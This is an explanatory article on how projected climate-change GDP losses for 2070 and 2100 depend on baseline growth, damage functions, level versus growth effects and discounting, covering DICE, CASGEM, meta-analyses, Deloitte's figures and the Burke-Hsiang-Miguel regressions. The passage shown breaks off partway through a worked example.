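# Projections of economic damage from climate change to 2070 and 2100, and the growth assumptions behind them

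## What a loss of GDP in 2070 or 2100 is measured against

Projections of economic damage from climate change estimate how much smaller the world economy, or one country's economy, will be in a future year, usually 2070 or 2100, because the planet has warmed. Economists usually express this loss as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Governments use these estimates to judge whether a climate policy is worth its cost, or to set a carbon tax.

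MIT's *How much will climate change affect the world economy?* (2026) reports published estimates of the economic damage from 3°C of warming, which the world could reach by the end of this century. They range from under 1 per cent of world GDP to more than 50 per cent, and the highest comes from a 2024 paper that has since been retracted.

A projected loss of GDP in 2070 or 2100 is the difference between two hypothetical economies, one in which the climate keeps warming and one in which it stays as it is while everything else continues. GDP without further climate change is the baseline, and the loss is how far GDP in the warming economy falls below it. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet for journalists, warns against simply adding up the costs of floods and droughts. Researchers also have to estimate how the economy would have developed without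 climate change, which nobody can observe.

### Below the baseline, not below today

The best-known single figure comes from *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015), which uses the past relation between temperature and growth to project that very high emissions would leave world output in 2100 23 per cent lower than if temperatures had stayed at their 1980–2010 levels. Mongabay's headline *Rising global temperatures could shrink paychecks by almost one fourth* (2015) is easy to read instead as a fall of almost a quarter from today's pay.

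The development economist Charles Kenny points out in *Climate Change May Have Only Small Effects on Long-Run Global GDP* (2022) that the baseline behind the 23 per cent loss grows by 3.1 per cent a year. By his arithmetic, the world economy without climate change would be about 15.6 times as large in 2100 as in 2010 (1.031⁹⁰). With the 23 per cent loss, it would be about 12 times as large.

An economy that grows twelvefold in 90 years grows by about 2.8 per cent a year, and the damage is equivalent to cutting annual growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points. The world reaches in 2100 the size it would otherwise have reached about eight and a half years earlier. The output missing in 2100 alone is about 3.6 times everything the world produced in 2010. These figures all describe the same gap, which can seem trivial or ruinous depending on the unit.

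Kenny also considers the worst case in the same research, a loss of about 50 per cent, and puts the economy of 2100 at about seven times its 2010 size. That seems close to what the fast-growing baseline would give, since half of 15.6 is 7.8, but Kenny attaches the 50 per cent loss to very low baseline growth. If income per head grew 1.2 per cent a year, about the rate in the slow-growth scenario that Burke and colleagues used, it would reach only 2.9 times its starting value after 90 years, and losing half would leave it at about one and a half times its starting value.

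In these projections, the world of 2100 is therefore richer than today's, even after the damage, because of the assumed growth. This holds only on average. Burke and colleagues project that 5 per cent of countries will be poorer in 2100 than they are now under the fast baseline, and 43 per cent under the slow one.

Headlines can still mislead about what a loss is measured against. The title of Guenther (2025), *Climate Change Could Cut the Economy in Half*, reads as if half of the present economy were about to disappear. Redmond-King's *OBR forecast for cost of impact of climate change on GDP*, commenting on a similar warning from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, makes the comparison explicit by saying the economy would be "half the size it would otherwise be".

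An estimate of GDP "without climate change" also has to specify the date from which warming is excluded. Burke and colleagues hold temperatures at their 1980–2010 average for the 23 per cent figure, but count from pre-industrial temperatures when they compare their results with other models. *The Effects of Climate Change on GDP in the 21st Century* (Shirley and Swanson, 2025), from the US Congressional Budget Office, estimates that US GDP in 2100 will be on average 4 per cent lower than if temperatures stayed unchanged after 2024, with a 5 per cent chance that it will be at least 21 per cent lower and a similar chance that it will be at least 6 per cent higher. A loss counted from 2024 leaves out any damage already done by earlier warming, which a loss counted from pre-industrial times includes. Comparisons between studies often ignore this, and some of the apparent disagreement comes only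 from different starting points.

### From growth to dollars

Behind a figure such as "4 per cent in 2100" stands a chain of assumptions, each feeding the next. An integrated assessment model is a model that joins the whole chain in one set of equations. In order, the links are these:

1. **Baseline growth.** The modeller assumes a path of population and income up to 2100, often one of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five standard storylines that researchers share so that their results are comparable.
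2. **Emissions.** An economy of that size uses energy, and the energy releases carbon dioxide. How much depends on technology and policy as well as on income.
3. **Warming.** A climate model turns the emissions into a rise in temperature. Climate scientists can give this only as a fairly wide range.
4. **Damage function.** A formula turns the amount of warming into a percentage loss of output.
5. **Percentage loss.** The formula's result for a given year is the share of baseline GDP that goes missing.
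6. **Dollars.** That share, multiplied by baseline GDP in the same year, gives the loss in money.

Write Y₀ for baseline GDP in a given year and Y₁ for GDP in the same year with warming. The percentage loss L is then

L = 1 − Y₁ / Y₀

and the loss in dollars is L × Y₀. A damage function supplies the missing piece, Y₁. In the form that Tol (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, takes from William Nordhaus's models of the early 1990s, warming scales output down directly:

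Y₁ = Y₀ × 1 / (1 + D)

D is the damage at that year's level of warming. If D is 0.05, output is 1/1.05 of the baseline, a loss of about 4.8 per cent.

Baseline growth affects a damage projection in two ways. It helps determine emissions, and it sets the size of the economy to which the percentage loss is applied. If a modeller assumes faster growth and no change in how the world gets its energy, the model will project more warming, a larger dollar loss and a richer world in 2100. The dollar loss can therefore rise just because the modeller assumed faster growth.

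Most of the disagreement is about the fourth link, because researchers can obtain a damage function in more than one way. Structural models calculate total damage from separate impacts, such as lower crop yields and less productive workers, and often trace these through trade and prices. For statistical estimates, researchers directly measure how GDP moved with past weather or temperature and extend that relation to a hotter future. At 3°C of warming, the structural models in MIT's survey mostly give losses ranging from under 1 per cent to 5 per cent, though one allows a gain of up to 3 per cent. Many of the statistical estimates range from losses of around 10 per cent to far larger ones.

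### Level effects and growth effects

Much of that difference depends on whether a hot year reduces the economy's output or its growth rate. Under a level effect, output is lower while the heat lasts, but afterwards growth continues as before or output catches up. Under a growth effect, warming lowers the growth rate itself, and each year's loss adds to the last.

The projected loss depends heavily on whether heat reduces the level of output or its growth rate. If heat lowers output by 0.3 per cent only while it lasts, output in 2100 is 0.3 per cent below the baseline, however many hot years came before. If heat instead lowers growth by 0.3 percentage points in each of the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the ratio of output to the baseline shrinks by a factor of about 0.997 each year. Since 0.997 to the power of 74 is about 0.80, output in 2100 is about 20 per cent below the baseline.

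Burke and colleagues give a starker comparison in their supplement. If one degree of warming lowers the level of output by 1 per cent, output is 1 per cent lower a century later, but if it lowers the growth rate by 1 percentage point, output is about 62 per cent lower. Compounding makes little difference when the effect is small and the period is short. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes an earlier Congressional Budget Office projection in which climate change lowers annual US growth by 0.03 percentage points from 2020 to 2050. This leaves GDP 1.0 per cent lower in 2050, close to the sum of the annual reductions.

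A growth effect needs a different formula, because this year's output now depends on last year's damaged output and not only on this year's temperature. In the version that Burke and colleagues use for income per head in each country,

Y₁ this year = Y₁ last year × (1 + g + δ)

where g is the baseline growth rate and δ is the change that warming makes to it. In hot countries δ is negative. In cold ones it can be positive. Marshall Burke, quoted in Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990*, compared the slow accumulation of such losses to "death by a thousand cuts".

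Level and growth effects can look alike for decades, which is one reason the argument has been hard to settle. Tol shows that a level loss that rises every year also makes growth look slower. If level damage climbs steadily from nothing today to 5 per cent of output in 2100, measured growth will be about 0.07 percentage points a year below the baseline over that period. Once warming stops, growth returns to its baseline rate under a level effect and the loss stays at 5 per cent, whereas under a growth effect the gap widens every year for as long as the higher temperature lasts.

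The GDP loss from a hot year may vanish the next year, fade over a decade or never fade. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, separate these temporary, persistent and permanent responses, and find that the projected loss is much smaller if the effect is even slightly less than permanent.

### Four figures that headlines confuse

Even when two studies project the same damage in every year, their headline numbers may differ by orders of magnitude, because there are several ways to summarize those damages in one number.

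The simplest measure is the loss in a single year. Carbon Brief's *OBR net zero is much cheaper than thought for UK* gives an example from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, in which 3°C of warming this century could leave UK GDP in the early 2070s 8 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. Such a figure looks like those reported for recessions, which is a little misleading. World GDP per head fell by about 2.5 per cent in 2009 and rebounded the next year. A climate loss of the same size, as MIT explains, would be more like a recession whose losses the economy never makes up.

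A cumulative figure combines losses from several years. Deloitte (2022) gave both a cumulative and a single-year figure in one sentence of a press release, which said that unchecked climate change could cost the world economy $178 trillion over 50 years, "or a 7.6% cut" to world GDP in 2070 alone. The $178 trillion is a total for the half century, while the 7.6 per cent is the gap in the final year, although the "or" suggests that they are the same quantity. Deloitte gives the total as a present value, not a plain sum of yearly losses, so dividing it by 50 would not yield the loss in an average year.

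A present value is also a sum over time, but the analyst first reduces each future loss by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for every year until it occurs. A loss of $1 trillion 74 years from now counts as about $230 billion today at a rate of 2 per cent, and as about $55 billion at 4 per cent. Deloitte's *Global Turning Point* puts the gain from rapid decarbonisation between 2021 and 2070 at $43 trillion in present value. Deloitte measures this gain against a "climate-damaged baseline", an economy that has already taken the losses, which is the reverse of the usual comparison.

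Present values also depend on the year in which the count of damage ends. Marshall Burke, Noah Diffenbaugh and colleagues estimate in a 2026 *Nature* paper (abstract reproduced by Climate Attribution) that one tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 had done $180 of discounted damage by 2020 and will do another $1,840 by 2100. In an example from the same research, published by Stanford University (2026), one additional long-haul flight a year caused about $165 of discounted damage through 2020, and those emissions will cause about $25,000 more between 2021 and 2100. Both results assume that warming slows growth, which pushes most of the harm into later decades.

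The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Modellers calculate it by running their models twice, once with expected emissions and once with a small extra amount in a single year, then dividing the difference in discounted damage by the number of extra tonnes. According to MIT, published values range from $10 or less to several thousand dollars per tonne, and the US government has used figures from $1 to $190 at different times.

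Some of that spread arises because the estimates cover different damages. The $41 a tonne in Kerlin (2026), in *The High Cost of Climate Change on Worker Productivity*, covers only the cost of heat stress to labour, whereas the roughly $1,013 that Down To Earth reports from the *Nature* paper is based on a relation between temperature and total economic output. A cost per tonne also does not show how much poorer the world will be in 2100, because it measures the damage from one additional tonne, while the total loss depends on all the tonnes emitted.

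### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures current production. If a flood destroys a thousand houses, GDP does not fall by their value, and rebuilding them adds to it. Deaths reduce GDP only by what the people who died would have produced. Shirley and Swanson call GDP an imperfect measure of the consequences of warming and leave health and national security out of their estimate.

How much it matters that GDP leaves out some harms depends on which ones are added. Kopits and colleagues started from GDP-based damage within the United States and estimated a social cost of carbon, counting only harm to that country, of $10 to $65 a tonne for emissions in 2030. They then added deaths from changing temperatures and wildfire smoke, valued at what people would pay to avoid the risk, and the range rose to $46 to $99. Adding just these two categories, in a rich country, more than quadrupled the low end.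 The researchers MIT consulted have no usable estimates for crime, mass migration or biodiversity loss.

A world total also doesn't show who bears the loss. If everyone starts with the same income, a 5 per cent cut for all and a 50 per cent cut for one person in ten reduce GDP equally, but as Kenny notes, most economists would call the concentrated loss far worse. The projected losses do look concentrated. In the main estimate by Burke and colleagues, which puts the world loss at 23 per cent, average income in the poorest 40 per cent of countries is 75 per cent below the baseline in 2100, while the richest fifth of countries gain slightly.

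Kenny gives the example of the US bombing of North Vietnam in the 1960s, which destroyed more than half of the country's bridges and killed at least tens of thousands of people. When the economists Ted Miguel and Gerard Roland looked for lasting effects of US bombing on poverty, consumption or literacy through 2002, they found no robust sign of any. Long-run GDP is a poor measure of the kind of harm the bombing did, and a small projected loss in 2100 is compatible with a great deal of suffering before then.

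Even among people who measure the loss in GDP, there are three main views. One is that warming will take a few per cent from an economy that will be several times larger than today's. Another is that warming slows growth itself, so the losses compound and may reach a fifth of world output or more by 2100. The third is that the case for cutting emissions rests mainly on the chance of outcomes far worse than any central estimate, so the average loss is the wrong thing to look at.

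## First view: warming takes a few per cent from a much larger economy

Economists who take the first view estimate that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by about 1 to 5 per cent, after adding up the costs of heat, rising seas and poorer harvests. In most baselines, the world economy grows by several hundred per cent by 2100. If both numbers are roughly right, climate change will be expensive, but the world will still be much richer than it is today.

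### An inventory of the American economy

The damage estimate goes back to *To Slow or Not to Slow* (1991), in which the Yale economist William Nordhaus set out to estimate what 3°C of warming would cost the United States. He grouped the sectors that made up the country's 1981 national income, about $2.4 trillion, by how sensitive they were to climate. Farming, forestry and fishing, which he judged highly sensitive, produced 3 per cent of that income. Moderately sensitive sectors such as construction, energy and hotels produced another 10 per cent. He expected warming to have a negligible effect on the remaining 87 per cent, which included factories, banks, shops and government offices.

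Nordhaus then put dollar values on the few effects for which he had data:

| Effect of 3°C on the US economy of 1981 | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Farms (midpoint of −10.6 and +9.7) | −0.45 |
| More electricity for cooling | −1.65 |
| Less fuel for heating | +1.16 |
| Land lost to the sea | −1.55 |
| Protecting sheltered coasts | −0.90 |
| Protecting open coasts | −2.84 |
| **Total** | **−6.23** |

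Nordhaus's estimate of total damage is 0.26 per cent of national income. About $5.3 billion of this comes from sea-level rise, and all other effects combined add a net loss of less than $1 billion. The figure for farming is the midpoint of a range more than three times as wide as the total damage. Nordhaus could at most guess whether warming would help or hurt construction, water transport and recreation.

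He raised the figure to about 1 per cent to allow for what he could not measure, so about three quarters of the 1 per cent is this allowance. He called the adjustment "purely ad hoc" and added a hunch that the true effect was unlikely to exceed 2 per cent. He extended the estimate from the United States to the world by assuming that the world economy of 2050 would have the same mix of sectors as the American economy of 1981, but warned that small, poor countries might suffer severely.

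Nordhaus acknowledged that this was a first attempt with very little data. It is important because he and others built on it.

### How DICE turns degrees into dollars

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is the best-known integrated assessment model, and the US government has used it to calculate the social cost of carbon. Nordhaus developed the first version around 1990. In the latest one, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe, world output in each five-year period is

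Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Here A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour and γ, set at 0.3, determines how much capital contributes. These terms give what the world could produce in a stable climate. Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share lost to warming. Today's production causes emissions that raise Ω in later periods. Barrage and Nordhaus search for the path of emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare, with the welfare of later generations discounted.

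DICE fixes the path of productivity in advance, and warming cannot change it, so damage lowers the level of output but barely affects its growth rate. A little of the damage carries over into later years because a poorer world has less to invest.

The damage function itself is one line:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

where T is warming in degrees since 1765. Because T is squared, twice the warming does four times the damage. The formula has only one free number, so once the modeller decides the loss at 3°C, the loss at every other temperature follows.

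Barrage and Nordhaus add three estimates to reach a loss of 3.1 per cent of output at 3°C. Their survey of published studies gives 1.6 per cent, up from 1.2 per cent in the previous review. A separate study of tipping points adds 1 per cent. The last 0.5 per cent is a judgment about impacts that the studies leave out, including biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest. The 2016 version, in Nordhaus's *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017), gave a loss of 2.1 per cent. That earlier damage function was fitted to 26 studies, most of them heavily down-weighted, and according to *The mortality cost of carbon* it barely covered deaths.

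The two versions imply these losses:

| Warming | DICE-2016 | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 4.5°C | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 12.5% |

The bottom two rows are not very reliable. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put a "warning label" on the formula in the working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, because they had calibrated it for 1 to 4°C and had very little evidence beyond that. Their baseline, which assumes current policies, stays within that range this century. The final version projects 3.6°C of warming and a loss of 4.4 per cent in 2100. But the working paper's baseline passes 5°C by 2150, and the social cost of carbon includes damage that far ahead, so part of that figure comes from temperatures at which the modellers distrust the formula.

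Losses of this size still justify a good deal of climate policy, so people who cite DICE as a reason to do nothing are misreading it. In the path that Barrage and Nordhaus find best, the world cuts emissions by 39 per cent by 2050 and 84 per cent by 2100, relative to no policy. Warming reaches 2.6°C, and the net gain is about $120 trillion in present value.

### Building the total from separate impacts

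In 1991, Nordhaus valued each impact and added up the results. This method misses interactions between sectors. If harvests fail in one region, food prices rise elsewhere, farmers there plant more, and consumers have less to spend on other things.

Most structural models use computable general equilibrium to deal with this. The economist represents every industry and region with equations and solves for the prices at which supply matches demand. The economist runs the model first without climate change, then again with lower crop yields, less productive workers and some coastal land lost to the sea. Firms and households adjust in the second run, for example by using more fertiliser on poorer land. The damage is the difference in GDP between the two runs.

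An earlier OECD project shows what such a model usually includes. *The Sectoral and Regional Economic Consequences of Climate Change to 2060* covers crop yields, land and capital lost to sea level rise, fish catches, hurricane damage, labour productivity, health care, tourism and energy demand. The related *Consequences of Climate Change Damages for Economic Growth* estimates a loss of 1.5 to 4.8 per cent of world GDP by the end of the century. That estimate excludes extreme weather, water stress and large-scale disruptions.

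Takakura and colleagues (2019) went further than most by also putting a money value on deaths. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* lists their losses as 1.1 per cent at 2°C, 4.7 per cent at 4°C and 9.5 per cent at 6°C. Dividing each loss by the square of the warming gives 0.28, 0.29 and 0.26, so a simple quadratic describes the results rather well. The matching coefficient is 0.24 in DICE-2016 and 0.35 in DICE-2023. Takakura's team built its total from separate impacts and got a result between the two versions of DICE, which is about the best support the first view has. That support is weakened because structural modellers share so many inputs. Many of them, for instance, take the effect of heat on workers from the same 2009 study.

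The newest large structural model, the OECD's CASGEM, gives less reassuring results. *Measuring the macroeconomic cost of climate change from the ground up* (Baptista, Costa and Unsal, 2026) describes the model, which divides 186 countries into 927 regions. It starts from local estimates of four hazards: heat makes workers less productive, floods destroy firms' capital, changing growing conditions alter harvests, and rising seas take land from housing and production. Trade, migration and supply chains then spread the local losses to other places.

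| Loss of GDP per head | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| World, current policies | 3% | 6.3% |
| World, very high emissions | 6% | 18% |
| OECD countries, current policies | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| OECD countries, very high emissions | 2.6% | 9% |

These losses are relative to a world whose climate stays at historical levels. Supply chains make them worse, since a flooded factory also holds up its customers. When Baptista and colleagues let workers relocate and trade patterns shift in their model, the world loss in 2100 under very high emissions shrinks by about 8 per cent, or roughly one and a half percentage points of GDP.

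The current-policy scenario, SSP2-4.5, leads to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100. DICE-2023 gives a loss of 2.5 per cent at that temperature, so CASGEM's 6.3 per cent is two and a half times as large. The ratio is much the same for very high emissions if warming reaches 4.5°C. *The climate and adaptation spatial general equilibrium model (OECD‑CASGEM)* reports "large associated uncertainty" in its abstract, and one model is not enough to overturn the others. But its results weaken the common claim that high estimates come only from statistical studies of GDP and weather, because CASGEM is a bottom-up model and can reach 18 per cent.

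### Two readings of the same literature

The 2024 version of Richard Tol's meta-analysis pools 69 estimates from 39 studies. The 13 estimates for 2.5°C average a loss of 1.7 per cent. Tol also fits several curves to all 69 estimates, and those that fit reasonably well give losses of 1.5 to 2.4 per cent at 3°C. He concludes that a century of climate change is no worse than losing a decade of economic growth.

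That conclusion describes the centre of a very wide range. Based on the spread Tol reports, the range within two standard deviations of the average for 2.5°C of warming runs from a gain of about 3.5 per cent to a loss of about 9 per cent. Bad surprises are larger than equally likely good ones, and poor countries are much more vulnerable than rich ones.

Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and Not So Far Between*, reach far higher figures from much the same literature. Barrage and Nordhaus interpret Howard and Sterner's result as a 9 per cent loss at 3°C, while *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* gives it as 6.7 per cent. The lower figure probably excludes catastrophic impacts, which Howard and Sterner estimate separately.

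Howard and Sterner's first complaint about earlier meta-analyses is double counting. Of the 13 studies Nordhaus pooled in 2013, five were his own and four came from the two other leading modellers. Authors often republish or lightly update an old estimate, so a simple average can count what is essentially the same estimate several times. When Howard and Sterner drop the duplicates, the damage curve gets steeper.

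Howard and Sterner also add variables for whether each study counted non-market harm, catastrophic impacts and effects on productivity. An estimate that ignores health and nature will be lower than one that includes them, and averaging the two would mix different measures of damage. They treat estimates above 4°C separately, because a few speculative points at high temperatures can change the shape of the whole damage curve. They then add 25 per cent to the non-catastrophic part of the damage for omitted impacts, following Nordhaus's practice.

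The choice of studies also affects the result. Howard and Sterner include estimates based on how GDP varies with the weather from year to year, which run as high as 23 per cent. Tol analyses these estimates separately.

In the working-paper version of his study, Tol writes that Howard and Sterner misread some papers, counted some estimates twice and included numbers that are not estimates of the total impact. He also has a decent answer to the concern about double counting in his own data, since his central curve hardly changes when he treats six of Nordhaus's studies as a single estimate and groups other related studies in the same way. Duplication may have distorted the small samples of 2013, but it cannot explain much of the gap today.

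Most of the remaining disagreement is about missing impacts. Tol averages what researchers have measured and accepts that the total is probably too low. He doubts that it is far too low, because that would require the missing impacts to be harmful on balance and researchers to have overlooked the most important ones for 40 years. Howard and Sterner try to estimate what a complete study would find. That is more useful to anyone who wants the total damage, but their answer depends heavily on the few studies that tried to include the impacts that are hard to measure.

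Barrage and Nordhaus have reservations about Howard and Sterner's sample and procedures, but they run DICE with the 9 per cent figure. This raises the 2020 social cost of carbon under the best policy from $50 to $124 a tonne, and holding warming to 2°C then passes a cost-benefit test that it fails under their standard assumptions.

### Deloitte's 7.6 per cent

The most widely quoted figure for 2070, the 7.6 per cent cut to world GDP, comes from Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on climate and sustainability. Its commercial interest in the subject is a reason to look at how it built the estimate, but not a reason to dismiss it.

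Deloitte used an in-house structural model and assumed that warming would reach around 3°C towards the end of the century, so 2070 would be somewhat cooler. A loss of 7.6 per cent in 2070 is therefore high for a model of this kind. DICE-2023 estimates a loss of 3.1 per cent at 3°C, and CASGEM does not reach 7.6 per cent under current policies even in 2100. The press release gives only a single percentage, so it does not show which impact accounts for the difference.

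If Deloitte's baseline grows by 2.5 per cent a year, a 7.6 per cent loss in 2070 would leave world output at the level it would otherwise have reached in about 2067.

Deloitte's 50-year total of $178 trillion depends mostly on the discount rate, as a rough calculation shows. World GDP was about $97 trillion in 2021. If the loss rises in a straight line from zero to 7.6 per cent of GDP over 50 years, and the discount rate equals the economy's growth rate so that the two cancel, the losses add up to about $188 trillion, close to Deloitte's total. If the discount rate is two percentage points higher than the growth rate, the same losses are worth about $100 trillion. Deloitte therefore seems to have used a discount rate close to the growth rate. The near-term discount rate in DICE-2023 is 4.5 per cent.

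Deloitte estimates that rapid decarbonisation would gain the world $43 trillion, about a quarter of the $178 trillion. The rest is damage the world would suffer anyway or money it would spend on the transition, so presenting $178 trillion as the benefit of acting overstates Deloitte's estimate about fourfold.

### Richer all the same

Charles Kenny, the researcher John Halstead and the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg all conclude that people in 2100 will be much richer than people today, despite warming.

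In the DICE working paper, world output grows from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100, in constant dollars. The population equation gives about 10.5 billion people in 2100, compared with 7.4 billion in 2015, so output per person rises from about $16,000 to about $73,000, a factor of 4.6. With the harsher damage function based on Howard and Sterner, the loss in 2100 is around 14 per cent, and the average person is still about four times as rich as in 2015. The loss would have to be almost 80 per cent for the average person in 2100 to be poorer than in 2015.

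So the conclusion would hold even if the damage estimate were badly wrong, which is its great strength. It is more sensitive to errors about growth, because nearly all of the reassurance in the argument comes from the growth assumption. Nordhaus's 2016 version assumes that output per person grows by an average of 1.9 per cent a year to 2100, which multiplies income by about five.

The loss would be large even in a much richer world. A loss of 4.4 per cent from a $774 trillion economy is about $34 trillion in a single year, more than a quarter of everything the world produced in 2015.

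### Keen's objections, and the replies

The Australian economist Steve Keen rejects the damage estimates altogether. In *Dr Keen: Economics "drastically underestimating climate damage"* (2020), he calls three of the methods behind them spurious.

The first is the assumption that about 90 per cent of GDP is safe because it happens indoors. This criticism is fair to the 1991 paper, which classed 87 per cent of output as negligibly affected. Nordhaus's examples of protected work were heart surgery and making microchips in clean rooms, but the same category included all of manufacturing, mining and trade, where many people work in the heat. A sector's share of GDP is also a poor guide to how much the rest of the economy depends on it. Farms produced under 3 per cent of American income in 1981, but nobody would expect losing half the food supply to reduce GDP by only 1.5 per cent.

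The reply is that newer structural models have dropped the indoor assumption. In these models, heat lowers workers' productivity, and trade spreads the effects of a bad harvest to other sectors. Tol points out that some of them hold air conditioning constant, so they may overstate the harm to workers. Most still give losses of a few per cent at 3°C, so dropping the indoor assumption does not by itself produce catastrophic losses. But CASGEM's higher losses suggest that the results depend heavily on how modellers replace it.

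Keen's second criticism is that some economists use today's differences between places to predict change over time. They compare incomes in warm and cool regions, find a modest gap, and treat it as the effect of warming. But these comparisons hold sea level, ocean currents and the world food market constant, whereas global warming can change them all at once. Howard and Sterner similarly argue that such comparisons miss sea-level rise, tipping points that have not yet happened and most extreme weather.

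Tol concedes that this is an assumption. He argues in its favour that the comparison captures how people have actually adapted to their climate, which researchers using other methods have to guess. Much of the evidence for small losses does not use the assumption. Without the comparisons between places and the surveys of experts, the estimates in Tol's table for about 3°C still range only from 0.7 to 2.5 per cent. The remaining estimates have a different weakness, which is that they count only the impacts that researchers thought to include.

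The third objection concerns expert surveys, in which Keen argues that optimistic economists diluted scientists' extreme warnings. In Nordhaus's 1994 survey, the average expected loss at 3°C was 3.6 per cent, but individual answers ranged from zero to 21 per cent. Larger, more recent surveys have produced averages of 8.5 and 9.2 per cent at 3°C, well above the DICE estimate. Tol notes that these surveys include some people who have not published on the subject. Even so, an estimate of only 3 per cent is hard to justify if one takes expert opinion seriously.

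Keen and several co-authors also criticised the shape of the curve in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021). The curve is a quadratic, so it rises smoothly and has no thresholds. Nordhaus had defended this in the manual for an earlier version of DICE by citing a 2008 survey of tipping points. He took it to show that there are no critical tipping points with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reaches at least 3°C. The critics, who include the survey's lead author, the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, say he misread it. Barrage and Nordhaus have since added the 1 per cent for tipping points, but they spread it along the same smooth curve and acknowledge that the formula does not reflect concerns about thresholds.

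## Second view: warming slows growth, and the losses compound

Economists who take the second view argue that warming slows economic growth, whereas DICE assumes it barely affects growth. They compare economic growth in hot and cool years and find that most countries grow more slowly when they are hotter than usual. If that continues through a century of rising temperatures, a small annual loss compounds into a fifth of world output by 2100, or about half in some recent estimates.

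This approach doesn't require researchers to list each impact of warming, because GDP already reflects the effects of heat on harvests, workers, power stations and the rest of the economy, including effects that no researcher has thought to study. The hard part is separating the effect of heat from the other things that affect GDP.

### Comparing each country with itself

Hot countries are poorer than cool ones on average, but they also differ in history, institutions and disease, so a comparison between Norway and Niger is weak evidence about heat. A panel regression, which uses data on many countries over many years, avoids this problem by comparing each country with itself. Nobody chooses which years are hot, so the weather works somewhat like a random experiment, with the cooler years as the control group. If a country normally grows by 3 per cent a year, but by only 2.4 per cent in years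 that are half a degree hotter than usual, the difference suggests that one extra degree lowers its growth by about 1.2 percentage points.

Dell, Jones and Olken pioneered this kind of work in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (2012), with data up to 2003. They assumed that temperature has a straight-line effect on growth, which could differ between rich and poor countries. According to Burke and colleagues, who compare these results with their own, an extra degree lowered growth in poor countries by about 1 percentage point or more. In rich countries, the estimates ranged from a gain of 0.26 points to a loss of 0.19, depending on how many earlier years Dell, Jones and Olken included. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. These results suggested that wealth protects an economy from heat, in which case growth would gradually solve the problem.

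### An inverted U that peaks at 13°C

Burke, Hsiang and Miguel kept the method but replaced the straight line with a curve. Their data cover 166 countries from 1960 to 2010, or 6,584 country-years, and their regression is

g_it = β₁T_it + β₂T_it² + λ₁P_it + λ₂P_it² + μ_i + ν_t + θ_i1 t + θ_i2 t² + ε_it

where

- g_it is the growth of GDP per head in country i in year t;
- T and P are the country's average temperature and total rainfall that year, weighted by where people live;
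- μ_i is a constant for each country, which absorbs whatever makes it grow quickly or slowly on average, such as its history or geography;
- ν_t is a constant for each year, which absorbs whatever hit all countries at once, such as an oil shock;
- the two θ terms give each country its own curved trend, so that China's acceleration since the 1980s does not count as an effect of the warming in those decades;
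- ε_it is everything left over.

Economists call μ and ν fixed effects. After removing them and the trends, the regression tests whether a country grew more slowly than its own growth trend in years when it was hotter than its own temperature trend.

β₁ comes out at 0.0127 and β₂ at about −0.00049. A negative β₂ makes the curve an inverted U, and its peak lies at −β₁/2β₂, or 13°C. The effect of one more degree depends on how hot the country already is:

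| Annual average temperature | 5°C | 10°C | 15°C | 20°C | 25°C | 30°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in growth, percentage points | +0.78 | +0.30 | −0.19 | −0.68 | −1.16 | −1.65 |

National output peaks at an annual average of 13°C, even though crops and workers cope well until somewhere between 20 and 30°C, because a country with that average still has plenty of hot afternoons. Each rise in the average pushes more working hours and more fields past the threshold, so output starts to decline gently long before the average reaches it.

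The curve suggests that the earlier result could also have another explanation. Rich countries lie on both sides of the peak, so a straight line drawn through them is nearly flat. Poor countries are mostly on the hot side, so a line through them slopes down. When Burke and colleagues let the effect of heat vary with both a country's usual temperature and its income, usual temperature mattered and income hardly did. If this is right, countries will become more sensitive to heat as they get hotter, rather than less sensitive as they get richer. But very few countries are both hot and rich, so while the data cannot show that rich countries respond differently from poor ones, they cannot rule out that heat has no effect on hot, rich countries.

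Two other findings strengthen the case. The curve for 1960–1989 is almost the same as the one for 1990–2010, so three decades of new technology and experience did not visibly reduce the damage. *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), tested whether the curve really reflects slow changes in institutions or industry that happen to coincide with warming. IMF forecasters know about such changes but do not predict the weather, so if those changes explained the curve, it should also appear when the IMF's forecasts replace actual growth. The curve appeared in actual growth but not in forecasts made a year or more ahead.

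### From one hot year to 23 per cent

To project losses to 2100, Burke and colleagues start from a country's average temperature in 1980–2010 and raise it in a straight line to the level that climate models give for 2100 under RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions. The rise is 4.3°C for the average person and between 2.7 and 5.8°C for individual countries. For each year, they read two points off the curve, one at the new temperature and one at the old. The difference is δ, the change in that year's growth:

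δ = h(new temperature) − h(1980–2010 average), where h(T) = β₁T + β₂T²

They add δ to the growth rate that the fast-growing scenario SSP5 assumes for that country and year, and apply the result to the previous year's income, which already includes earlier damage. They treat any temperature above 30°C as 30°C, because no country in the data has been hotter than that.

Take two imaginary countries, one with an average temperature of 25°C and the other with 8°C. Both warm by 4.3°C by 2100, and both would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year, which is close to the SSP5 average. The curve then implies the following:

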